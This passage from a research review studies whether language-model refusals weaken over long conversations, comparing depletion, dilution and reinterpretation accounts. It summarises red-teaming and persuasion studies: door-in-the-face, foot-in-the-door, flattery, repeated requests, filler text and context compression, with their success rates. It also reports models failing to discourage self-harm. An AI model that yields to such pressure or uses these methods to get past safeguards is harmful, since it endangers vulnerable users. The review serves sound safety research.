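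The fit alone can't establish this. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian curve with three others that assume nothing about beliefs, using seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were almost the same, at 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and 0.160 to 0.168 for the others. The Bayesian curve did better on small models trained on artificial data. When the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, its error was 0.049, against 0.062 for the next best. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

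### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

Several direct tests suggest that language models aren't exactly Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a requirement called the martingale property. Someone who updates correctly can't expect their prediction to drift in a known direction, because they would already have moved it there. They found that the models violated this property and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

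Models can also update in the right direction by the wrong amount. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters a series of coin flips, one per turn. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently became too confident. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models update more consistently with the theorem, but its measure is the correlation between expected and observed updates, which can be high even if a model overshoots every time.

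If a model overshoots by giving each piece of evidence twice its proper weight, the midpoint in the worked example falls from 25 examples to about 6, the same as if the prior had risen to −2. Someone watching the model stop refusing during the conversation couldn't tell whether it had a weak prior or overreacted to the evidence, and might mistake either for fatigue.

Taking part in a conversation can also bias a model. In another test by Samanta and colleagues, models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute. They sided more with the person describing the dispute when they replied along the way than when they only read the same account. Perhaps a model treats its own sympathetic replies as further evidence for that person, although they contain no new facts. If so, a model could drift towards compliance without the user adding any new information.

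Newer models may come closer to updating correctly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule without reasoning, but improve drastically when they can reason and run code. But working out a probability on request is a different task from responding to context in one's own behaviour, so a model could calculate the odds correctly in its reasoning and still slip into a persona after fifty examples.

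The direction of each update matters more than its exact size in deciding whether refusals wear down. Even if a model updates too much on evidence, or the evidence loses its effect too quickly, the model's response still depends on what the earlier turns contain and not just on how many refusals they include.

### From matching examples to real conversations

The smooth curve depends on examples that are all alike, but real conversations are more like stories. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, for example when the hero fell into a hole and later when he rescued the creatures trapped there. They note that such changes are hard to model directly because the amount of evidence varies enormously from one passage to the next.

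For a conversation, it makes more sense to give each turn its own weight:

$$\ell_t = \lambda_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is positive if turn $i$ makes complying seem more appropriate and negative if it makes refusing seem more appropriate. With a prior of −4, ten turns with $w_i = 0.1$ raise the chance of compliance from 2% to only 5%. One more turn with $w_i = 4$ raises it to 73%. That turn could be the bookshop customer's remark that she has finished the novel. The same rule can produce a slow decline in refusals or an abrupt one, like the drop in Llama-3-8B's refusal projection at the first turn of an attack.

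If researchers choose the weights after seeing the replies, the formula can fit any conversation. To test it, they would have to measure each turn's weight separately, perhaps by adding that turn to many new conversations, and then predict the result of combining several turns.

The experiments by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues are also quite different from a multi-turn failure. They used yes-or-no questions about personality, mostly with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and fitted averages rather than individual conversations. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards an even split between yes and no. The experiments included no dangerous requests, and no refusal appeared among the examples.

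The prediction about past refusals also depends on which patterns of behaviour the model has learned. If it has learned only two, an assistant that complies and one that refuses, every refusal is evidence for the one that refuses. But if it has also learned a pattern in which people refuse several times and then give in, early refusals fit that pattern as well as they fit steady refusal. If that pattern were common enough in the training text, a perfectly Bayesian model would behave as if its refusal were wearing down.

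## Whether an earlier refusal makes the next one weaker

If a model has learned that people who keep saying no eventually give in, each refusal in the context should make the next one less likely. Jordan tested this directly in August 2026 by putting a refusal into a conversation and measuring how the model handled the request that followed. The test covered nine commercial models, five from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and two from Google.

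The experiment adapts the door-in-the-face technique. Jordan used 60 questions, each asking for one unflattering opinion about a kind of institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. The larger version of that question asked the model to rank every agency, present the ranking as objective fact and call anyone who disagreed a fool.

Every conversation ended with the same small question, word for word, and only what came before it varied. In the first group, the user asked the question directly. In the second, the user began with a larger version of the question, and the model's own reply stayed in the context. The third group began with a harmless factual question about the same kind of institution, which the model answered. The fourth began with the larger version of a question on a different topic.

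Jordan ran each combination ten times, which gave 600 conversations per model for each kind of opening. Two models from other companies judged every final reply, and a reply counted as compliance only if both classified it that way. To check the judges, Jordan labelled 100 replies without seeing their verdicts. Where the two judges agreed, Jordan's label matched theirs 91% of the time.

| Model | Asked directly | After an answered harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing a larger version |
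|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

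(The unrelated refusals come from a second round of runs with its own baseline. The two baselines differ by about two points at most, so some of the changes given below differ slightly from the gaps between columns.)

An earlier refusal of the larger version of the request raised compliance by 36.5 percentage points on Opus 5 and by 13.7 to 25.8 points on three other Anthropic models. It lowered compliance by 15.5 points on GPT-5.6 sol, 16.0 on Haiku 4.5 and 23.0 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and barely changed it on the remaining two models.

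### What depletion predicts for each opening

If an earlier refusal makes the next one weaker, compliance should have risen on all nine models after the unrelated refusal. It rose on two, by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5. It fell significantly on five, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, and did not change significantly on the other two.

All nine models complied more often after the related refusal than after the unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was significant on seven. Depletion predicts no difference, since each conversation contains one refusal. The result fits reinterpretation, because a request for one opinion looks modest after a demand for a complete and "objective" ranking of the same companies.

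The harmless question lowered compliance on every model, by 3.7 to 34.5 points. Depletion would not be expected to cause this drop, because the model hadn't refused anything. An ordinary earlier turn can evidently have a large effect on these questions, so a direct request is an imperfect baseline.

Five of the models complied more often after an unrelated refusal than after an answered harmless question. For GPT-5 mini the figures were 33.0% and 11.5%. Depletion could explain this if any earlier turn makes these models stricter and refusing undoes part of that effect. But the two openings also differ in topic. A factual question about advertising agencies may make an unsupported accusation against one of them seem out of place, while a refusal about something else would not. Jordan notes that no condition used a harmless question on an unrelated topic. Without one, the opinion questions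 are evidence against depletion on most models but can't rule out a small effect masked by a larger one.

A general effect of refusing can't easily explain the differences between models. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about the same number of questions when asked directly. After refusing the larger version, Opus 5 complied more often and Gemini less often on 29 of the 60 questions, and the reverse happened on none. If refusing weakens later refusals, it does so only in some models, presumably because of how their developers trained them.

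### The two models that seem to wear down

Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 were more likely to answer a question after refusing an unrelated request, as depletion predicts. Jordan paired each question with five different unrelated requests, and the gain on Opus 5 was between 14.2 and 20.0 points in every set of pairings, so one odd combination can't explain it.

Jordan attributes the gain to contrast, meaning that a modest request looks reasonable after the model has declined something extreme, even on another subject. All the opening requests were extreme, so the experiment can't distinguish contrast from depletion on these two models. A test could instead open with a mild, unrelated request that the model refuses. The gain should then be the same as before if depletion is the cause, but small or absent if contrast is.

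The depletion account could also be tested easily by adding more refusals. On Opus 5, one unrelated refusal lowered the log-odds of refusing by about 0.74. If each refusal had that effect, ten would lower the model's refusal rate on a request from 99.9% to less than 40%. The contrast account gives no reason to expect such a large drop, because ten extreme requests would make the final request look only a little more modest than one would.

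Some of the gain on Opus 5 may not come from refusals. In the conversations that opened with the larger version of the same question, both judges called the first reply a clear refusal only 57.5% of the time. Jordan read 15 of these replies and found that four gave the full ranking. Opus 5 answered the small question 42.3% of the time after a clear refusal, compared with at least 97% otherwise. Among refused openings alone, the gain is still 27 to 34 points, depending on how Jordan weighted the questions, so the related refusal does have an effect. But the openings on unrelated topics came from the same set of larger requests. Opus 5 presumably answered some of those in part as well, and ranking one industry sets a precedent for criticising another. Answered openings can't explain much of the gain on Opus 4.5, which clearly refused nearly all the opening requests.

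### Requests for something usable

Jordan also tested six of the models on requests from ten public collections, leaving out the openly harmful ones. Each model got only requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which made 399 pairs of model and request in all. Jordan ran each pair once in each of the four conditions.

The door-in-the-face gain disappeared, as no model complied significantly more often after refusing a larger version of the request. Compliance on Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 7.

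This run also gives a better comparison for depletion, because the harmless question now made little difference. Jordan's figures imply that all six models complied about 6 to 25 points less often after an unrelated refusal than after an answered harmless question. Opus 5, which had seemed to wear down on questions of opinion, complied about 17 points less often, so here it seemed, if anything, to become firmer. But each model saw each request only once per condition. The refused request also came from the same category as the final one, and a second dubious request could make the user look suspicious and so hide some of the wearing down.

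Most of the refused requests in the public collections were for something a person could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send, while the opinion questions were only for a judgement. To test how much this difference mattered, Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic, and asked it in four fresh conversations. The models answered 263 of the 265 every time. If rewriting had made no difference, about 29 would have been answered every time by chance.

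The result shows that refusals can depend on the kind of material requested even when the topic stays the same. It doesn't show that a conversation can change how a model interprets the original requests, because the rewritten requests are new ones. If a user asks for instructions, is refused, and then gets a general explanation, a judge who looks only at the topic may count this as a multi-turn failure, even though the model may have applied the same policy to a different request.

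Jordan suggests that a refusal sets a policy that the model then keeps following, and that its effect depends on how much it ruled out. In nearly all its refusals of the opinion questions, the model said it lacked the knowledge to answer and would only be guessing. Such a refusal leaves room for a single opinion, labelled as such, but a refusal to write harmful instructions also rules out a shorter version of them. Opus 5 often ended its refusals by offering something milder. Requests that matched such an offer succeeded far more often, but the association disappeared once Jordan accounted for the kind of material requested and whether the model had really refused the larger version.

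The requests were mild and followed at most one earlier refusal. Outside researchers can't read the activations of these commercial models, so the experiment can't show whether the model represented the small question differently or only replied to it differently. The opinion questions all followed a single template, and Opus 5 had refused each one at least once in a screening test.

### Twenty refusals

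*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) studied seven open models that could use tools to do things such as send emails or transfer money. In one experiment, the researchers filled the conversation with up to 20 seriously harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal they had written, and then presented a new harmful task. Scripted refusals are adequate for this test because the model processes them just as it would its own.

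On the researchers' own set of 400 harmful tasks, the models acted safely 90% to 99% of the time after 20 refusals, compared with 6% to 83% with no earlier turns. Earlier turns without refusals also helped. After 20 ordinary tasks, the models acted safely 58% to 92% of the time. The results were more mixed on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks by other researchers.

| Model | Safe with no earlier turns | Safe after 20 ordinary tasks | Safe after 20 refusals |
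|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 78% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27% | 74% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 81% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63% | 85% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66% | 74% | 82% |
| Gemma 4, 4B | 74% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 74% | 88% | 81% |

Five of the seven models became safer after 20 refusals, while Qwen3-30B and the smaller Gemma became less safe. Four models did worse after refusals than after the same number of ordinary tasks, which is the direction depletion predicts.

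The same models behaved differently on the other set, which counts against depletion because a general weakening should have appeared on both. After 20 refusals, Qwen3-30B acted safely at least 90% of the time on the researchers' own tasks but 22% of the time on AgentHarm. Sun and colleagues suggest that the scripted refusals confused some models because they were unlike the replies those models would have written. The refused requests were also closer to the researchers' own tasks than to AgentHarm, so a model that had learned a narrow pattern from them would apply it more reliably to the researchers' tasks. Neither explanation for the 41-point drop has been tested.

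Sun and colleagues also followed the refusals with ordinary, harmless tasks. All seven models refused these tasks more often, whereas they should have refused them less often if refusing is tiring. For most models the rate had little room to fall because it started close to zero, but the smaller Gemma's rate rose from 15.7% to 20.8% after 20 refusals. However, 20 attempts at fraud or theft are a fair reason for a model to be more cautious about a bank transfer requested afterward.

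### Conversations that open with a refusal

Data from ordinary attacks also seem to show that refusals last. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) had one model try to draw unsafe replies from six others in five-turn conversations across seven languages. It succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations, but in only 6.6% of those where the first reply was a refusal. The researchers attribute this to the refusal staying in the context and making the rest of the conversation harder to steer.

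The comparison exaggerates the effect of a refusal because an attack counted as successful if any of the five replies was unsafe, including the first. A conversation that opens with a refusal has only four chances left to succeed, and the first turn produced the most successes. In English, the four larger models had given an unsafe reply in 21% of conversations by turn 1 and in 36% by turn 5. The 54.7% also includes the refused conversations, which were 29% of the total. Without them, the success rate was about 74%, which makes the gap wider than reported, but this wider gap is exaggerated for the same reason.

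The openings weren't equally harmful either. Models refused about half of the openings taken from a public collection of blunt questions, but only 12% of those written for the study. A model that refuses an opening probably treats the whole subject as dangerous, and would have resisted the later turns even without its first refusal in the conversation. To measure the effect of the refusal itself, researchers could take openings that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes deflects harmlessly, then follow both kinds of reply with identical messages.

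Even without a comparison, the 6.6% shows that refusals don't wear down quickly, at least under this attack, if they wear down at all. After one refusal and four more turns of pressure on the same subject, these models gave no unsafe reply in more than nine out of ten conversations.

### When the model has already said yes

Compliance can rise without any refusal in the conversation. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models how to make regulated drugs and related chemicals. They tested seven principles of persuasion in 126,000 conversations, comparing each persuasive message with a matched version that left out the persuasion. Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% without persuasion to 51.3% with it.

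Commitment, a version of the foot-in-the-door technique, had the largest effect. The user first asked a similar but easier question, which the model answered, and then asked the real one. Compliance averaged 83%, compared with 47% when the user asked directly. According to per-model figures that Jordan quotes, which count partial answers, the rate rose from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 32.7% to 65.8% on GPT-5 mini, but by only 15.9 points on Haiku 4.5. The averages imply that Haiku already complied about 82% of the time when asked directly, so its rate had little room to rise.

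Depletion doesn't explain this, since the model hadn't refused. Nor does a simple tendency to keep saying yes, because in Jordan's experiment answering a harmless question made each of the same three models less likely to comply with the next request. The two studies used very different requests, but together they suggest that the content of the earlier answer matters. An answer about a closely related chemical is a precedent for the next answer, whereas describing what advertising agencies do is no precedent for insulting one. Meincke and colleagues compared the two-turn conversation with a direct request, so they can't separate the effect of the model's answer from that of the user's first question. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models give their own messages no special weight, which suggests that an answer supplied by the user might work just as well.

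### Praise, disappointment and argument

People who want a different answer often flatter, plead or complain, which could weaken refusals in a way that looks like depletion.

In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, praising the model's clear explanations raised compliance slightly, from 19% with the matched message to 26%. A shared identity raised it more, from 23% to 45%. The models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them.

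Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) got a different result in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* with 296 clearly harmful requests. They added a short appeal based on praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to each request and told the model not to refuse. They tested three Qwen3.5 models before and after training them on flattering, over-agreeable replies.

| Model | Refusals before training, request alone | Before training, with pressure | After training, request alone | After training, with pressure |
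|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 41.9% | 65.2% | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 9B | 87.2% | 90.9% | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 35B | 88.9% | 91.9% | 80.4% | 64.2% |

Before the training, all three models refused more often under pressure, perhaps because the instruction not to refuse was a clue that the request was one to refuse. After the training, pressure made the two larger models refuse less often but still made the smallest refuse more often. So whether pressure works depends at least partly on what a model has learned about pleasing people. Changing the largest model's training to limit how much flattery it learned brought its refusal rate under pressure back to 90.5%.

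Wang and colleagues gave each request only one of the four appeals and pooled the results, so their figures don't show whether disappointment works better than praise. Each conversation was also a single message, so none of the appeals followed an earlier refusal. A user's disappointment may have a different effect after three refusals than before any.

Sustained argument seems to work on recent models. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report that five turns of argument from a simulated user can get models to write essays denying well-established facts, which they refuse to write when asked directly. But each turn can also give the model a new reason to comply, which reinterpreting the request would require, so the result can't show whether earlier refusals contributed anything.

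### The same request again and again

No published study appears to have run the obvious experiment, which is to send a model the same request 20 times in one conversation, leave every refusal in the context, and record the chance of refusal each time. *SoK*, by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, comes close. It found that repeating a request with slight rewording raised compliance by only 2 to 6 points.

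Other work mentions the situation without measuring it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of attacks, lists insistent repetition of an instruction as a known form of persuasion but gives no success rate for it. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes chatbots that repeat a refusal word for word in emotionally or ethically sensitive conversations while the user escalates or stops replying. It treats the repetition as a problem because the user needs something better, such as an acknowledgement of their view or a different way forward. A chatbot that repeats the same wording could still be growing less likely to refuse each time.

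Any such experiment would need a baseline from fresh conversations, because some requests succeed on a second try anyway. In the screening, Jordan took requests outside the openly harmful set that a model had refused once and asked each again in four new conversations. Between 2% and 15% of them, depending on the model, got some refusals and some answers. These shares are rough, since they change a lot with how replies that the judges disagreed on are counted.

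Repeated requests also change how the user appears to the model. Researchers could separate the effect of the user's insistence from that of the model's refusals by keeping the repeated messages and replacing each refusal with a neutral reply of the same length, such as a request to wait. If compliance rose only when the refusals were present, that would be the first good evidence that refusing weakens later refusals. Opus 5 would be the natural model to test, first with questions of opinion and then with requests for usable material, where a single refusal seemed to make it firmer.

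## Whether length alone weakens refusal

OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which did not name the case but said that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later.

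OpenAI described an effect without explaining its cause. The weights stay the same during a conversation, so the training can't degrade, but its influence on the replies can. After several hundred messages, the context holds far more text and the model has had far more chances to fail. It may also have given the same warning many times and read a lot about the user. Any of these could explain the change. To test whether length alone is enough, researchers have to add text unrelated to the request.

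### Adding meaningless text

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added as many as 200,000 tokens of filler to each task in AgentHarm, the set of harmful tasks for tool-using models that Sun and colleagues also used. The filler was random tokens, fiction, related Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. The main results are for random tokens placed after the task description.

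| Model | Refusals as filler grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest filler tested |

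The range for Grok reflects a discrepancy in the paper. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the results section puts it at half its original level, which would be about 40%.

Not every model refused less often as text was added, as each should have if extra text always weakened safety training. In the log-odds formula, a positive $c$ means that refusals became rarer. The value of $c$ was positive for Grok but negative for GPT-4.1-nano, at least up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano then refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, so its refusals didn't change in a consistent direction.

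The loss of general ability makes the refusal rates hard to interpret. With 200,000 tokens of filler, Grok refused less often, but it could no longer complete the harmless tasks, and its score on the harmful ones had fallen sharply too. The drop in refusals was therefore not a multi-turn failure.

A rise in refusals can also be a sign of failing ability. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused many of the new refusals. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found a similar rise with harmless questions. Models read between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of facts about an invented universe, then answered questions about it, some of which contained a false premise. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of the false-premise questions with the shortest text and 79% with the longest. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 90% by 128,000 tokens. Since the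 questions weren't dangerous, the models probably declined because they couldn't find or verify the answer.

The position of the filler also matters. In a chat, earlier turns come before the latest request, but the main filler experiment put the extra text after the task. Filler before the task reduced performance less. Sun and colleagues' experiment with ordinary earlier tasks is closer to a real conversation, and its result was the opposite of what dilution predicts. After 20 harmless tasks, all seven models acted more safely on AgentHarm than with no earlier turns.

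### When the harmful text is hard to find

Surrounding text can dilute a harmful passage, making it harder for a model to detect. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers (models that label text as safe or unsafe), counting strict and loose settings of the same classifier separately. They put a short unsafe passage into neutral Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 words to about 33,000. The classifiers detected 76% of the unsafe passages at the shortest length and 25% at the longest.

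To test length without dilution, the researchers also repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the same number of words. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%. Length alone therefore seems to reduce detection somewhat, but most of the loss came from surrounding the unsafe passage with other text.

Measurements inside six of the classifiers support this. As the neutral text grew, the classifiers' attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Shortening the context helps only if the unsafe passage remains. Detection rose from 48% to 70% when the classifiers read only that passage, but fell to 24% when they read the same amount of neutral text instead.

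These results are about classifiers that search for harmful text, whereas in a multi-turn failure the harmful request is usually the latest message the chat model receives. Chat models also handle length much better when the request is explicit. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 harmful requests in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. In one condition the context stated the request outright, and in three others the model had to infer the harmful goal from incomplete information. The table gives the share of safe outcomes.

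| Condition | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request stated outright, average | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Request stated outright, Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| Goal inferred, averages for the three conditions | 52% to 60% | 40% to 46% | 40% to 45% |

Length had little effect on most models when the request was explicit. Four of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had no failures at any length. Gemini 3 Flash is a clear exception, so developers can't assume that every recent model is immune. (These figures may miss some partial failures, because an attack counted as successful only if the reply got the highest possible score for harmful compliance.)

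Having to infer the goal had a much larger effect than length. It lowered the average by 40 to 48 points without any filler, and adding 64,000 tokens of filler lowered it by another 12 to 15. The models could usually work out harmless goals presented in the same way, so trouble understanding the text doesn't seem to explain the gap. This fits reinterpretation better than dilution, because the same goal gets a different response when it looks different. Reinterpretation and dilution may also work together, since length lowered the average more when the harm was implicit.

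### Long conversations with real and simulated users

Unlike filler, each message in a real conversation can change what the next one means. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. But a test with real transcripts still found that conversation history affected a newer model.

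In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply to a section of a conversation, then repeated the test with more of the earlier messages included. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the shorter history and 41.1% of the time with 350 more messages.

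This is close to the situation OpenAI described, but it doesn't isolate length. The additional messages came from the same troubled conversations and included replies from older chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, that had often endorsed the user's delusions. Moore and colleagues partly controlled for this by counting how often the earlier replies showed the behaviour being measured. With that control, the model still discouraged harm about 4 percentage points less often after another 100 messages. But the control leaves out everything the user wrote, which could easily have affected how the model read the latest message. The self-harm conversations also came from only six people.

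GPT-5.4 almost never actively helped with harm, and the extra history had no detectable effect on how often it did. The model became less likely to step in, but the test didn't show that it became less likely to refuse. A safeguard that relies on the model to raise a concern may weaken sooner than one that relies on it to decline a request.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, studied a user who never gives up. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing the user. At the first reply, 85% to 100% of responses were safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%. (Salmani and Lewis count each message separately, so their depth of 101 corresponds to 51 replies.)

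On one request, Llama-3.2-3B's rate of safe replies fell from 100% to 43% over the first five steps, then to 22% over the next 45. If each added exchange had lowered the log-odds of a safe reply by the same amount, almost no safe replies would have remained by the end, so a constant effect of length doesn't fit. The pattern could fit an effect of length that shrinks as the conversation grows, a change in how the model reads the request, or the influence of the model's own unsafe replies, since the conversations continued after the first failure.

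Salmani and Lewis also found that the simulated user's messages tended to look safer over time, while the replies became less safe. They suggest that the earlier history caused the decline. But they acknowledge that a short follow-up can look harmless by itself and still ask for more of something harmful. Llama Guard 4, the classifier that judged the messages, is also less reliable on long text. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it detected 56% of unsafe passages at the shortest length and only 7% at the longest. If it read the conversation along with each reply, it may have missed failures near the end, and the real decline would be steeper than measured.

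More turns don't always mean fewer refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn tests of eight models on AgentHarm and reports an average difference of about 6 percentage points, with four models refusing more often in the multi-turn test and four less often. The comparison is rough because the two tests also used different prompts and tools. Eliav cites a more direct comparison, a 2026 study by Prasad with 80,433 trials, which found that a model's tendency to agree with users depended far more on the content of the earlier conversation than on its length.

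### Losing refusal in a single compressed message

Refusal can also weaken without a conversation. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested software that shortens a model's input by turning the text into a smaller set of learned vectors. Developers train it to keep enough information to reconstruct the original text. It normally compresses long documents and leaves the user's question as text, but Nguyen and Lin compressed the whole request.

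Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 63% to 11% after compression. With the same kind of compression, Llama-2-7B's rate fell only from 97% to 86%. With a different kind, Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 96% to 37%. The models still answered nearly all harmless requests.

None of these requests followed an earlier refusal, so depletion can't explain the loss. Dilution can't either, because compression makes the input shorter. Nguyen and Lin argue that the software learned to preserve the meaning of the text but not the features that trigger a refusal, since nobody trained it on refusals. As in reinterpretation, the model responds differently because its input looks different, but no new fact or purpose has made the request seem more acceptable.

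In the two models examined, compression also lowered the refusal projection to the level of requests that the models would answer. Llama-2 still refused most of the harmful requests, so its behaviour was another case that changed less than the large fall in the projection suggested. Adding a direction associated with refusal to the compressed vectors restored many of the lost refusals, so the model could still refuse if its input contained the right signal. On one public set of harmful requests, this addition raised Mistral's refusal rate from 20% to 81%, above the 63% it had without compression.

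The models tested were small and older, and the setup was unusual. The results are a reason to test refusals whenever software condenses part of a conversation, but they don't show that every method of condensing weakens refusal. A written summary that keeps the harmful purpose explicit might not weaken it at all.

### Restating the rules

If rules lose their influence through dilution, repeating them near the end of a conversation should restore it. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested reminders on models that had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points, an academic tone and a word limit. At each turn, the user asked for something that conflicted with the rules, such as a personal anecdote.

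In one example, the limit was 130 words. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 118 words at the first turn, 170 at the second, and 160 at the third. After a reminder at the fourth turn, it wrote 125. The model kept to the limit again even though the conversation was longer and all the old messages were still in the context.

If following the rules had used up a reserve, restating them shouldn't have refilled it. But a quick recovery could still occur under a learned rule that makes each refusal weaken the next. Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at 3 and fall by 0.3 with each of ten refusals, which leaves a 50% chance of refusing. A reminder that adds 2 would raise the chance to 88%, even though the earlier refusals still had their full effect. In a fresh conversation, the same reminder would raise it from 95% to over 99%.

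Dongre and colleagues also examined whether drift builds up from turn to turn. They measured $D_t$, the difference between a model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 at turn $t$, and fitted the line

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

If drift grew by the same amount each turn, $b$ would be zero and $a$ would be positive. The paper reports values of $b$ from −0.96 to −1.43 without reminders, and interprets a negative $b$ as a force that pulls the model back towards a stable level.

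A simpler interpretation is possible. When $b$ is −1, the two $D_t$ terms cancel, leaving $D_{t+1} = a$ plus noise, so the drift at one turn has no influence on the drift at the next. Two of the three estimates of $b$ were within 0.05 of −1. The estimates are rough, since each conversation had only eight turns, but they look nothing like what a reserve that shrinks at every turn would produce.

Reminders also worked less consistently than the example suggests. In a more realistic customer service simulation, they reduced the average difference from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12%, and drift sometimes resumed afterwards. In the rewriting task, they lowered the estimated stable level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it slightly for Llama-3.1-70B, from 14.8 to 15.7.

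The larger problem is that this experiment was about formatting. The models had no harmful requests to refuse, so refusing could not have worn them down. They may not have forgotten the rules either. A model that adds an anecdote when the user asks for one may be giving priority to the latest instruction, and a reminder makes the rules the latest instruction. A safety experiment would need to repeat the rules after a series of refusals and compare the effect with that of the same reminder in a fresh conversation.

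### Bringing back earlier warnings

A long conversation that contains warning signs can make a model safer. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it was looking for ways to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. The safety summaries it announced in May 2026 do this by carrying short notes about serious earlier warning signs into the new chat.

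OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases on tests that covered several conversations. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the size of these improvements is unclear. If the percentages are relative, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%.

The gains across conversations suggest that missing context causes some failures. A new chat contains no old refusals and very little text, so depletion and dilution both predict that the model will be most reliable there. But in OpenAI's test cases, it was less reliable without information from the earlier chats. A question about medication doses may look routine in a new chat, but not after the user has talked about suicide. This is reinterpretation in the opposite direction from most attacks, because the earlier conversation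 makes the question look riskier rather than safer.

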